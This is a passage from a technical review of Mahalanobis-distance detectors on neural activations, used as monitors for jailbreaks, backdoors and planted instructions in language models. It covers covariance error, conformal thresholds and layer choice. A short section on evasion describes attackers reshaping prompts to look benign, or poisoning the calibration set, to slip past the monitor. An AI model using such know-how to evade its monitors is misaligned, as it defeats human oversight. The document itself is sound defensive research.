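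The covariance of 10,000 distinct tokens still has an inverse, so software would give no warning. The effect on that inverse can be calculated by replacing the 50 tokens of each prompt with one scaled average and 49 contrasts between tokens, chosen so that all 50 are independent. At ρ = 0.5, the average has 25.5 times the variance of a single token and each contrast has half. The sample covariance is the same as for 200 independent examples with τ = 25.5 and 9,800 with τ = 0.5, so the equation for g applies again. The contrasts dominate the estimate in most directions, and they exclude the half of the variance that comes from differences between prompts.

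| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size for a variance | Effective γ | Average score of a token from a new benign prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.41 | 6,940 |
| 0.1 | 6,711 | 0.61 | 7,450 |
| 0.5 | 755 | 5.4 | 13,200 |
| 0.9 | 246 | 16.7 | 66,000 |

The usual formula doesn't predict the last column from the effective γ, because no single sample size describes both the variances and the inverse. Collecting more prompts would solve the problem, but using longer ones would not. At ρ = 0.5, even with unlimited tokens from the same 200 prompts, tokens from new benign prompts would still score about 1.9 times too high.

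The same arithmetic applies to 10,000 prompts written from 200 templates. In practice, ρ varies across directions. Comparing the variance of prompt or template averages with the variance of single examples gives an estimate of ρ.

### Do activation spectra follow the Marchenko–Pastur law?

*EigenTrack* uses the Marchenko–Pastur law as a baseline for language-model activations. It takes a sliding window of tokens from one answer, joins the activations of several layers into one vector per token, and computes the eigenvalues of the covariance of these vectors. A small recurrent network, trained on labelled examples, classifies the answer from 22 statistics of these eigenvalues, including two measures of their distance from the law.

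*EigenTrack* justifies using the law here by argument rather than measurement. It says that layer normalization and the usual training methods leave activations with a mean near zero and weak correlations between coordinates. But layer normalization acts across the coordinates of a single token, so it does not make different coordinates uncorrelated across tokens, give them equal variance, or make consecutive tokens independent.

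*Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026), a thesis on the same detector, models activations as approximately isotropic Gaussian, with equal variance in every direction. A few paragraphs later, it states that a trained model's covariance "rarely conforms" to the pure law and adopts the spiked model instead. One of its histograms shows a bulk of small eigenvalues with a few large outliers. This fits a spiked model, but many covariances with gradually declining eigenvalues would look similar.

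In the experiments, eigenvalues from hallucinated answers were closer to the law than those from factual answers, but they may still have been far from it. With 50 tokens and eight layers of 4,096 activations, γ is about 655, and the law predicts that the largest nonzero eigenvalue exceeds the smallest by only 17%. Neither work tests whether the eigenvalues of real windows have a spread nearly that small. The classifier reached an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.94 for hallucinations across seven models, which shows that the 22 statistics carry information about the labels, but they could do so even if the law fit badly. The labels are also a rough proxy, since the "hallucinated" answers were responses to questions unrelated to the accompanying passage.

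The plain detector's score does not depend on Σ, but the raw eigenvalues do, so a spectrum far from the law is not evidence against the detector's formulas. A better test is to fit the detector to half of the benign prompts and score the other half. At d = 4096 and n = 8,192, independent Gaussian activations should give scores with an average near 8,196 and a standard deviation near 256. If activation lengths varied by 10%, the average would rise by only about 2%, but the standard deviation would be about 1,700.

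### Dividing by the length

The simplest repair divides every activation by its own length, x/‖x‖, both when fitting the detector and when scoring new inputs. Müller and Hein call this Mahalanobis++. They tested it on 44 ImageNet models with five sets of anomalous images, and measured the share of anomalies missed at a 5% false alarm rate:

| Model | Ordinary distance | After dividing by length |
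|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 models | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L/16, augreg, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 21.0% | 23.9% |

Only the last three models got worse. The two augreg transformers probably did so because the lengths of their activation vectors were already well behaved, so dividing by them removed information without fixing anything. This explanation has not been shown to apply to the standard ResNet-50. The contrastive ResNet-50 contributes more than a point of the average gain, but the other 43 models still improve by about 6.6 points on average.

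Other measurements support the length explanation. Normalization reduced the mismatch between class variances from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B but left it at 0.05 for the augreg transformer. SwinV2-B failed 10 of 17 simple noise tests before normalization, missing at least a tenth of the images in each, and failed none afterward.

Normalization also spread false alarms more evenly across classes. The ordinary images that SwinV2-B's detector wrongly rejected came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalization and 728 after. Rejecting 5% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at random would affect about 920 classes, so some classes still had more than their share of false alarms.

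Dividing an activation by its length completely removes a random scale only if the scale multiplies the whole activation, including the mean. In the model at the start of this section, the scale multiplies only the deviation from the mean. If the mean is much longer than the deviations, ‖x‖ is nearly constant and the division changes little.

Dividing by the length can even make matters worse when one coordinate is occasionally large. If the other coordinates have a total length of 64 and one coordinate is sometimes 100, the length rises from 64 to about 119 on those inputs, and the division shrinks all the other coordinates by almost half. Müller and Hein tested only image models, so it is unclear how well the method works on language models, which have such large coordinates.

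### Robust covariance estimators

Statisticians have long used estimators that give less weight to extreme examples. For data with mean zero, Tyler's estimator is the solution of

Σ̂ = (d/n) ∑ᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ / (xᵢᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ xᵢ)

with the trace of Σ̂ held fixed. Each example is divided by its own squared Mahalanobis distance, so multiplying an example by any constant leaves the estimate unchanged. The estimator recovers the shape of the covariance but not its overall size.

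*Concentration of measure and spectra of random matrices* (2009) finds that the Marchenko–Pastur equation is not robust, because the eigenvalues of the ordinary sample covariance have a different limit when the data are elliptical. According to *Random matrix theory and robust covariance matrix estimation for financial data*, heavy tails inflate the largest sample eigenvalues, which makes the data seem to have fewer important directions than they do. For uncorrelated elliptical data, the eigenvalues of Tyler's estimator do follow the Marchenko–Pastur law.

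Zhang, Cheng and Singer (2014) prove in *Marčenko-Pastur law for Tyler's M-estimator* that, for γ below 1, a rescaled version of Tyler's estimator converges to the ordinary sample covariance on Gaussian data. The estimator therefore removes the extra error due to varying vector lengths but keeps all the error due to a small sample. When γ = 0.5 and the true variances are equal, its smallest eigenvalue is still 0.086 after rescaling. It does not exist when d exceeds n, so it cannot be used with 1,000 prompts in 4,096 dimensions.

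Maronna's estimators, a broader family, reduce the weight of extreme examples less drastically. Couillet and colleagues also require more examples than dimensions, and show that these estimators do not converge to any fixed matrix when n and d grow together.

Drašković and Pascal reach a similar conclusion for Mahalanobis distances. They consider the sample covariance that could be computed if the scale factor √τ were known and could be removed from each example, leaving only the Gaussian part. Robust estimates are much closer to this matrix than to the true covariance, increasingly so in higher dimensions. They therefore recommend setting thresholds with the rescaled F distribution instead of the chi-squared distribution, even for robust distances.

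None of this changes the scale of a new input. Its score still contains its own τ, so even a perfect robust estimate would leave the 20% spread in the first table. Dividing the input's deviation from the class mean by that deviation's whitened length would remove τ, but it would also give every input the same score. Mahalanobis++ avoids this by measuring length from the origin instead of the class mean, so the score still depends on the angle between the input and the mean.

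### Adjusting the covariance for each input

Atypical training points can increase the estimated variance in directions where anomalies lie. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, try to correct this without identifying those points. They divide activations by their length, take the part f of each new input's activation that lies in the low-variance directions, and replace the estimated covariance Σ̂ with Σ̂ − ffᵀ when scoring that input. They argue that the smaller covariance makes the distance more sensitive along f.

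The algebra points the other way. With r for the deviation from a class mean and p = fᵀΣ̂⁻¹f, the adjusted squared distance is

rᵀΣ̂⁻¹r − (rᵀΣ̂⁻¹f)² / (p − 1)

Guo and colleagues report that p is far above 1 in their experiments, so the adjustment lowers the score. It largely cancels the effect of f's length, so it is closer to a second normalization than to a correction of the training covariance.

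Their results fit that reading. The table gives the share of anomalies missed at a 5% false alarm rate:

| Training data and model | Ordinary distance | Normalized baseline | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 47.6% | 18.9% | 14.6% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 58.1% | 35.8% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 60.4% | 51.8% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 27.1% | 33.2% | 26.9% |

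In the first three rows, the normalized baseline already achieved most of the improvement. That baseline apparently uses the covariance of all the data instead of the covariance within classes, which may be why it did worse on the vision transformer. Adding the adjustment without restricting it to low-variance directions changed the baseline's results by less than 1.5 points in either direction. With the restriction, the share missed on ResNet-50 fell to 52.2%, but on the vision transformer it rose to 86.3% until Guo and colleagues switched to the covariance within classes.

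Across four ImageNet models, the full method reduced the average share missed from 58.4% to 49.7%. More than four fifths of that gain came from ResNet-50. The vision transformer and a Swin model each improved by about 0.2 percentage points. DINO, a model trained without labels and tested separately, improved by one point. Guo and colleagues leave language models to future work.

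## Setting a threshold that keeps its promise

The Gaussian formulas for the false alarm rate can fail on real activations. A designer can instead set the threshold from the scores of benign inputs that were not used to fit the detector. Errors in the covariance then affect those scores in the same way as the scores of new benign inputs.

### The conformal guarantee

Suppose the designer holds out m benign inputs and wants a false alarm rate of α. For a new input x, compute

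p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as s(x)) / (m + 1)

and flag x if p(x) ≤ α. Statisticians call p(x) a conformal p-value. It measures how x ranks among benign inputs and is not the probability that x is harmless. With m = 1,000 and α = 1%, the rule flags every input that scores above the tenth-highest held-out score.

The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the 1,000 held-out inputs and a new benign input are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution, the new input's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks. It lands in the top ten with probability 10/1,001, just under 1%, and ties can only lower this probability. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) states the result for any score and any distribution. The guarantee therefore holds even when the covariance is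 badly estimated, although detection power falls.

The designer must choose every part of the detector, including the layer and the amount of shrinkage, before looking at the held-out scores. The network also should not have trained on the held-out inputs, since Maciejewski and colleagues found that training images score lower than new ones.

With m held-out inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so the target false-alarm rate can't be lower than that. A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 held-out inputs. With only 500, the smallest p-value would be about 0.2%, so the rule would never flag anything.

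The held-out set also has to contain only benign prompts, an assumption that *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) examines. If five of the 1,000 prompts are actually harmful and have the highest scores, a threshold set at the tenth-highest score is only the fifth-highest benign score. The false alarm rate falls to about 0.5%, and the detector misses more attacks. With ten such prompts, an attack has to score higher than the lowest-scoring of them to be flagged.

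Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, apply this method to the hidden states of language models. They project each prompt onto at most 32 principal directions and fit a Ledoit–Wolf covariance to each known jailbreak method. They then use held-out prompts from that jailbreak method to convert the Mahalanobis score into a p-value. The goal is to detect when a stream of attacks comes from a new jailbreak method, so a false alarm means mistaking a known method for a new one.

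The guarantee covers one prompt at a time. Every prompt in a stream is compared with the same held-out scores, which makes the p-values dependent. Bates and colleagues show how this affects a standard test that combines many p-values into one. With three times as many new inputs as held-out ones, the test's error rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%. Qian and colleagues therefore use separate validation streams to choose their alarm threshold.

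### How far the achieved rate can stray

The guarantee is an average over all the held-out sets that one might have drawn. A designer has only one set, which gives one threshold and one false alarm rate. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, give the distribution of that rate for independent scores without ties:

achieved rate ~ Beta(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is (m + 1)α rounded down

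For a 1% target this gives:

| Held-out inputs m | Standard deviation of the achieved rate | Range covering 95% of held-out sets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 points | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3 points | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 points | 0.8% to 1.2% |

With 1,000 held-out inputs, the true rate exceeds 1% for about 46% of held-out sets. Novello and colleagues checked the formula on more than 530,000 pictures of house numbers. They set a 10% threshold on each of 53 separate groups of 10,000 pictures and measured the rate on the rest. The rates closely followed the predicted distribution.

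*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) measured the spread in the false-alarm rate of a phishing classifier with a 1% target. The standard deviation was 0.6 points with 100 held-out emails, 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000. These values are lower than theory predicts, partly because all the samples came from the same pool of 2,000 emails. The paper reports zero spread with all 2,000 only because every sample then contained the same emails.

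A designer who wants confidence in one particular threshold can set it higher. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses the Beta distribution to find the lowest threshold whose false alarm rate is below the target with 95% confidence. For 1,000 held-out inputs and a 1% target, this is the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth, and the average rate falls to 0.5%. For confidence 1 − δ, the method needs at least

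m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

independent benign inputs. At 95% confidence, that is 59 for a 5% target, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. In one of the four settings that Gao audited, only 23 independent benign cases were available, too few even for a 10% target. The monitor therefore raised no alarms at all, and Gao declines to count the resulting zero false alarm rate as a success.

### Correcting the fitting scores instead

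Holding out data to set the threshold leaves fewer examples for estimating the covariance. Leave-one-out scoring needs no separate set because it scores each example with a detector fitted to all the others. For a Gaussian detector, this doesn't require a separate fit for each example.

Take a known mean of zero and S = (1/n) ∑ᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, and let q = xᵀS⁻¹x be the score of one fitting example x. Removing its contribution leaves the matrix S − xxᵀ/n. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives its inverse:

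(S − xxᵀ/n)⁻¹ = S⁻¹ + (1/n) S⁻¹xxᵀS⁻¹ / (1 − q/n)

Multiplying by xᵀ on the left and x on the right gives the leave-one-out score:

q + (q²/n) / (1 − q/n) = q / (1 − q/n)

This equation is exact for any data with q < n. (Dividing the remaining sum by n − 1 instead of n multiplies the score by (n − 1)/n.) Solving the equation for q gives the earlier formula for how much an input's score drops when the input is included in the fit.

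When the mean is estimated, leaving x out also moves the mean away from x, which lengthens the deviation by a factor of n/(n − 1). If S has the divisor n − 1, the leave-one-out score is

[n²(n − 2)/(n − 1)³] · q / (1 − nq/(n − 1)²)

With 8,192 examples in 4,096 dimensions, a fitting score of 4,096 then becomes 8,195 instead of 8,192. This difference is negligible compared with the benign scores' standard deviation of 256.

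Theiler's *The incredible shrinking covariance estimator* extends the identity to a covariance shrunk towards a fixed target. For ridge regularization, the designer computes q with S + λI in place of S and applies q/(1 − q/n) as before, inverting one matrix instead of n. The formula works even with fewer examples than dimensions, where the pseudo-inverse would give q = n and a division by zero. But it treats λ and the target as fixed, so it does not account for choosing them, or a set of principal directions, from the same examples.

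The identity also explains the earlier random matrix estimate of the average benign score under ridge regularization, k/(1 − k/n), where k is the average fitting score. With high-dimensional Gaussian data, nearly all fitting scores are close to k, so k can replace q in the identity.

*An adaptable generalization of Hotelling's T² test in high dimension* (Li, Aue and colleagues, 2016) gives an equivalent formula, computed from the sample eigenvalues alone, for a test of whether two populations have equal means. When the means are equal, the test statistic has the same distribution as the score of a new benign input, apart from the small error in the estimated mean. The paper's formula for the statistic's variance therefore applies to the detector too. In the earlier example with n = 8,192, λ = 0.1 and equal true variances, the two formulas put the 1% threshold at about 6,470. But if activation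 lengths varied by 10%, the standard deviation would rise from about 170 to about 1,200, and this threshold would flag well over a third of benign inputs. Leave-one-out scores would reflect the wider spread, but the calculated threshold is still useful for checking a detector.

Leave-one-out thresholds do not have the full conformal guarantee. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2024) describes the resulting p-values as approximations whose reliability depends on a stable fit. For the plain detector at γ = 0.5, removing one of the 8,192 examples raises the average benign score by only about 1, so the approximation should be good.

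The five-fold version takes less compute but can fail badly. Each fold's detector is fitted to only about 6,554 examples, so benign inputs score about 10,900 on average instead of 8,200. A 1% threshold set from those scores would be about 11,900, while the correct threshold for the detector fitted to all the data is about 8,810. Hardly any anomaly with Δ² = 300 would reach the higher threshold. Hennhöfer and Preisach also define a variant that removes the mismatch by comparing each held-out score with the new input's score from the same fold's detector.

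### Dividing 2,000 benign examples

Suppose a designer has 2,000 benign examples with 512-dimensional Gaussian activations and wants a 1% false alarm rate. The anomalies have Δ² = 100, and a detector with the true covariance would find 72% of them. The table shows the detection rate at an exact 1% threshold and how much the achieved false alarm rate varies:

| Examples for fitting | Examples for the threshold | Anomalies detected | Standard deviation of the false alarm rate |
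|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1,400 | 9% | 0.27 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37% | 0.31 points |
| 1,500 | 500 | 50% | 0.44 points |
| 1,900 | 100 | 56% | 0.98 points |
| 2,000 | 2,000 (leave-one-out) | 57% | about 0.22 points |

Moving from an even split to 1,500 examples for fitting and 500 for the threshold raises the detection rate by 13 percentage points, with a modest increase in uncertainty about the false alarm rate. Moving to 1,900 and 100 adds another 6 points but makes the false alarm rate almost unpredictable. A 0.1% false alarm target requires at least 999 examples for the threshold, which rules out both of these uneven splits. Leave-one-out scoring gives the highest detection rate and the most predictable false alarm rate, but it loses the exact guarantee.

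A detector that uses few dimensions needs less data for fitting. With 50 directions chosen in advance, a fit to 1,000 examples keeps 97% of the ideal separation, so at least half the data can be used to set the threshold.

Splitting also makes the results depend on which examples fall in which half, a drawback that *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) points out. *Derandomized Novelty Detection with FDR Control via Conformal E-values* (2023) combines the evidence from several random splits, ten in its demonstration, and finds the same outliers more consistently.

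### Good benchmark numbers and a bad threshold

Neither AUROC nor the false alarm rate at 95% detection tests the threshold that a detector will use in practice. AUROC doesn't depend on any one threshold. The false alarm rate at 95% detection uses a threshold set with the anomalous test inputs, by lowering it until the detector finds 95% of them. A designer who doesn't know what the anomalies will look like can't set a threshold that way.

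With 8,192 examples in 4,096 dimensions and anomalies with Δ² = 600, the plain detector has an AUROC of 0.999 and a false alarm rate of about 0.3% at 95% detection. With the chi-squared threshold, however, it would flag every benign input.

Gao used classifiers trained on an AI agent's activations, rather than Gaussian detectors, to predict whether the agent would follow instructions planted in the tool results it read. One classifier had an AUROC of 0.92 but, at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. Part of the gap between the AUROC and the detection rate arises because the AUROC was calculated over single attempts, while the threshold applied to the highest score among up to ten attempts at the same case.

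Other thresholds in the same test were set for at most 10% false alarms but produced 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao calculates a probability of about 0.2% that chance alone would produce the first excess, so the benign test cases probably differed from those used to set the threshold.

A monitor with a lower AUROC can still detect more at a low false alarm rate. In a separate experiment on predicting refusals, Gao trained a monitor specifically for false alarm rates up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% threshold rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. However, Gao had already seen the test results by then, and a similar attempt at 5% reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

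### A million benign inputs a day

Suppose a service receives a million benign inputs and 100 attacks each day. The attacks have Δ² = 300, and the detector uses the true covariance in 4,096 dimensions, so there is no estimation error.

| False alarm rate | Held-out inputs needed, at least | False alarms a day | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 10,000 | 81 | 0.8% |
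| 0.1% | 999 | 1,000 | 56 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 100 | 32 | 24% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, reviewers would read about 124 alarms for each real attack. Lowering the rate makes alarms more credible, but it misses more attacks and requires more held-out data. Averaging one false alarm a day would require a rate of one in a million. *Image Anomalies* (Ehret, Davy et al., 2018) describes this way of setting thresholds for image analysis, where a detector tests every pixel. The method divides the tolerable number of false alarms by the number of tests and takes the Mahalanobis threshold from the chi-squared law. Without such a law, a one-in-a-million rate would require 999,999 held-out inputs, but relying on the law is risky because a mistaken Gaussian assumption does the most damage in the extreme tail.

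The false alarm rate also depends on whether one input means a single step or a whole task. If an agent takes ten steps and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one. The designer should then rank whole tasks, each by its highest step score, rather than single steps.

Deployed systems aim for false alarm rates well below 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's combination of a linear probe and language-model classifiers flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. That is 500 flags per million inputs instead of 3,800, with any real attacks included in both counts. The probe is a first stage that sends suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more compute. In an earlier two-stage version, the first stage passed on about 10% of traffic.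 A Gaussian detector with a 1% false alarm rate could be useful as a first stage even if it would raise too many false alarms on its own.

### When benign traffic changes

The conformal guarantee holds only while new benign inputs resemble the held-out ones. Bista and colleagues show that if the old and new benign populations differ by a total variation distance of ε (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the false alarm rate is at most α + ε. When they set a threshold for a 1% false alarm rate on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, the rate was 2.1%. Setting the threshold on the second collection instead gave a rate of 1.1%.

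The held-out inputs can be unrepresentative from the start. Bista and colleagues point out that emails confirmed as legitimate are not a random sample, since many were included because a filter or an analyst cleared them. A set of prompts selected this way would contain too few of the odd but harmless ones that score highest, so the detector's threshold would be too low.

Even without any change, the guarantee covers only the average over all benign traffic. For example, the monitor of Feng and colleagues at first flagged nearly all harmless Swahili conversations. If such conversations made up 0.5% of both the held-out set and the traffic, they would account for about half of the false alarms allowed at a 1% rate. The overall rate would still be 1%, as intended, but nearly all harmless Swahili conversations would trigger an alarm. In Gao's agent test, one monitor had a false alarm rate of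 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack, although the higher figure reflects only two false alarms in 14 cases.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) therefore reports false-alarm rates separately for several kinds of benign input. Its probes are trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can closely resemble ordinary security work. The benign inputs are unrelated short prompts, harmless prompts that are hard to tell from attacks, conversations with several turns and very long prompts. One common type of probe raised too many false alarms on long prompts when trained only on short ones.

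A designer can also set a separate threshold for each kind of input by ranking each new input only against held-out inputs of the same kind. This controls the false-alarm rate within each group, but the detector has to classify each input into a group when it arrives. At a 1% target, each group needs at least 99 held-out inputs, and about 1,000 to reduce the standard deviation of its false-alarm rate to 0.3 percentage points. Any update to the model changes its activations, so the designer must refit the detector and score a fresh held-out set after each one.

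### Inputs chosen to evade the detector

The guarantee covers only benign inputs. An attacker can rewrite a harmful prompt until its activation lies close to the benign mean. This lowers the detection rate without changing the false alarm rate, so checking false alarms would not reveal the attack. Kramár and colleagues report that their improved probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. An attacker who can slip harmful prompts into the held-out set can also raise the threshold.

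## Why results differ between layers

In a language model with 32 layers, a designer can fit the same detector to the activations at each layer, and the results usually differ. Harmful inputs may stand out more at some layers than at others. A small sample may also harm the detector more at some layers, or the activations at some layers may be further from Gaussian. With few test prompts, some layers will score higher by chance alone.

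### The best layer depends on the anomaly

In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) computed the Mahalanobis score after every operation, or module, of networks that classify chest X-rays. AUROC was highest in the earlier modules when they pasted grey squares onto the images, but peaked at a different depth for white rings.

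They then tried two real changes. In one, the network learned from X-rays without medical devices and the anomalies were X-rays with pacemakers. In the other, it learned from men's X-rays and the anomalies were women's. The AUROC values were:

| Anomaly | Network | Last hidden layer | Best module | Sum of all layers used | Same sum without the last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemakers | ResNet18 | 0.571 | 0.751 (module 51) | 0.645 | 0.714 |
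| Women | ResNet18 | 0.556 | 0.722 (module 44) | 0.643 | 0.703 |
| Pacemakers | VGG16 | 0.558 | 0.764 (module 40) | 0.660 | 0.674 |
| Women | VGG16 | 0.552 | 0.763 (module 43) | 0.630 | 0.667 |

Detection at the last hidden layer, the usual choice, was close to chance. Anthony and Kamnitsas chose the best module using the test anomalies, so its AUROC is somewhat inflated, but that could hardly explain a gap of 0.17 to 0.21. The difference between modules 51 and 44 is weaker evidence.

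Text classifiers behave similarly. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) compares detectors on more than 180 pairs of normal and anomalous data sets and reports that the last layer is rarely the best.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* looked for the best layer for detecting backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt. It scored the change in activation from one layer to the next instead of the activation itself. In Gemma-2-9B, the best layer was in the final third of the network for 11 of 14 backdoors. In Llama-3-8B, it was in the final third for only four and the middle third for seven. Template jailbreaks deviated most in the first few layers, and instructions planted in a document deviated most in the middle.

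### What a small sample does to the ranking

Every layer of a standard transformer has the same number of dimensions, and the designer normally runs the same prompts through all of them, so the ratio γ is the same at every layer. If the activations are Gaussian, the true covariance cancels from the plain detector's score, and the distribution of benign scores depends only on n and d. That distribution is therefore the same at layer 5 as at layer 25, however much the true eigenvalues differ.

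Eigenvalue distortion alone cannot make the plain detector's false alarm rates differ between layers. With a chi-squared threshold, the rates would all be wrong by the same amount. If they differ by more than chance can explain, the activations must not follow a Gaussian distribution or the examples must be dependent.

Estimation error also reduces the separation by the same factor, √(1 − γ), at every layer. This preserves the order of the layers but shrinks the gaps between them. Suppose an anomaly has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 300 at one layer and 200 at another. With d = 4096 and a 1% false alarm rate, the detection rates are:

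| Examples n | Layer with Δ² = 300 | Layer with Δ² = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| True covariance | 81% | 44% |
| 40,960 | 77% | 40% |
| 8,192 | 47% | 21% |
| 4,506 | 8% | under 5% |

A difference of 37 percentage points falls to about four when n is only 10% larger than d. Chance variation between layers can easily hide a difference that small.

Image networks often have more dimensions in deeper layers, so γ varies with depth. With 2,000 images, a layer with 64 channels has γ = 0.03 and keeps 98% of the ideal separation, while a layer with 512 channels has γ = 0.26 and keeps 86%. The average benign scores also differ, at about 66 and 688, so the deeper layer would dominate a simple sum. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, describes a method that divides each layer's score by its number of channels. Here, this gives averages of 1.03 and 1.34, but the standard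 deviations still differ, at 0.19 and 0.10. Standardising each layer's scores with the mean and standard deviation of held-out benign scores would equalise both the averages and the standard deviations.

Shrinkage makes the result depend on each layer's covariance, even when n and d are the same. In the earlier example with quiet and loud directions, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage slightly improved the detection of anomalies spread evenly over the whitened directions but made the detector miss almost all of those confined to the quiet directions. Two layers with the same covariance and the same Δ² could therefore have very different detection rates after shrinkage if their anomalies lie in different directions.

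False alarm rates can also differ between layers, because with shrinkage the correct threshold depends on each layer's covariance. Keeping only the top k directions can also make results differ, because those directions may contain most of the anomaly's distance at one layer and almost none at another. Comparing layers at one fixed λ or k therefore partly tests how well that setting suits each layer. Tuning the setting separately for each layer would fix this, but it also makes a good result by chance more likely.

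### Layers that are less Gaussian than others

Activation lengths may be nearly constant at one layer and vary widely at another. In the earlier example, varying the lengths by 10% lowered the AUROC from 0.99 to about 0.60. The AUROC would therefore differ greatly between two such layers, even though the anomaly is equally far from the benign mean at both.

The plain detector's scores on new benign prompts can show that a layer's activations are not Gaussian, without any harmful examples. For Gaussian activations, the standard deviation of these scores should be the same at every layer. If it is several times larger at one layer than at the others, that layer's activations do not fit the Gaussian assumption.

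Dependence between examples can also vary with depth. In many chat models, every prompt ends with the same formatting token. Before the first layer, that token's activation is the same for all prompts, so its covariance is zero. The activation starts to reflect the rest of the prompt only as the layers bring in information from earlier tokens. Prompts written from a shared template may likewise have almost identical activations at layers that mainly represent wording, and more varied activations at layers that represent meaning.

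The diagonal scores in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* differ in scale between layers, and the method standardises them before combining them. These differences can arise even if the activations are Gaussian at every layer. On the calibration data, the average squared diagonal score equals d, the number of coordinates, at every layer, by the same kind of identity that fixes the plain detector's average on its fitting data. But the spread of the scores depends on the correlations between coordinates, which a diagonal covariance ignores. For Gaussian data, the variance of the squared score is twice the sum of the squared entries of the correlation matrix, which ranges from 2d with no correlation to 2d² with perfect correlation.

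### The best of 32 layers on 100 prompts

Suppose a designer has 50 benign and 50 harmful validation prompts, and the true AUROC is 0.90 at every layer. The standard error of an estimated AUROC A with n₁ anomalous and n₀ normal inputs follows from a formula by Hanley and McNeil, which *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of acute lung failure, used to check its sample size:

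SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Here Q₁ = 0.818 and Q₂ = 0.853, so

SE² = (0.090 + 0.401 + 2.089) / 2,500 = 0.00103

and the standard error is 0.032.

The largest of 32 independent Gaussian values lies about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean on average. Layers are not independent, however. They score the same prompts, and each layer of a transformer adds to the activation it receives from the one before. If any two layers' estimates have correlation ρ, their shared error moves all the layers together and does not affect which one wins. The expected AUROC of the best layer is then approximately

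A + 2.07 · SE · √(1 − ρ)

This slightly overstates the result because AUROC cannot exceed 1. The table allows for that limit:

| Correlation ρ between layers' estimates | Expected AUROC of the best layer | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

At ρ = 0.8, the worst layer would score about 0.87 and the best about 0.93, even though all 32 are equally good. In practice, neighbouring layers have more similar errors than distant ones, so chance can produce a smooth hump in a plot of AUROC against depth. A smooth curve therefore doesn't prove that the layers at its peak are better.

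Showing that two layers differ in AUROC takes many more prompts than most safety studies use. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many cases a study needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two medical tests given to the same people. If one test has an AUROC of 0.80, detecting a difference of 0.02 requires 909 to 3,709 cases in each group, and detecting a difference of 0.10 requires 36 to 142. The lower end of each range applies when the two tests give strongly correlated results, as neighbouring layers probably do.

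Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured the effect of reporting only the best result. They shuffled the labels in two sets of cancer data, which left nothing to learn, and tried 124 variants of ten standard classification methods. The median error of the best variant was 31% on the colon cancer data and 41% on the prostate cancer data. A search over 32 layers, three shrinkage settings and two token positions would cover 192 detector variants.

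The simplest protection is to choose the layer on one set of prompts and report its performance on another. *TrajGuard* chose its eight layers this way, using jailbreaks that shared no prompts or templates with the test set. When data are scarce, nested cross-validation serves the same purpose. An inner loop chooses the settings using part of the data, and an outer loop measures the error on examples not used in that choice. *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) tested this method on data with no real difference between the classes.

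### Learning a weight for each layer

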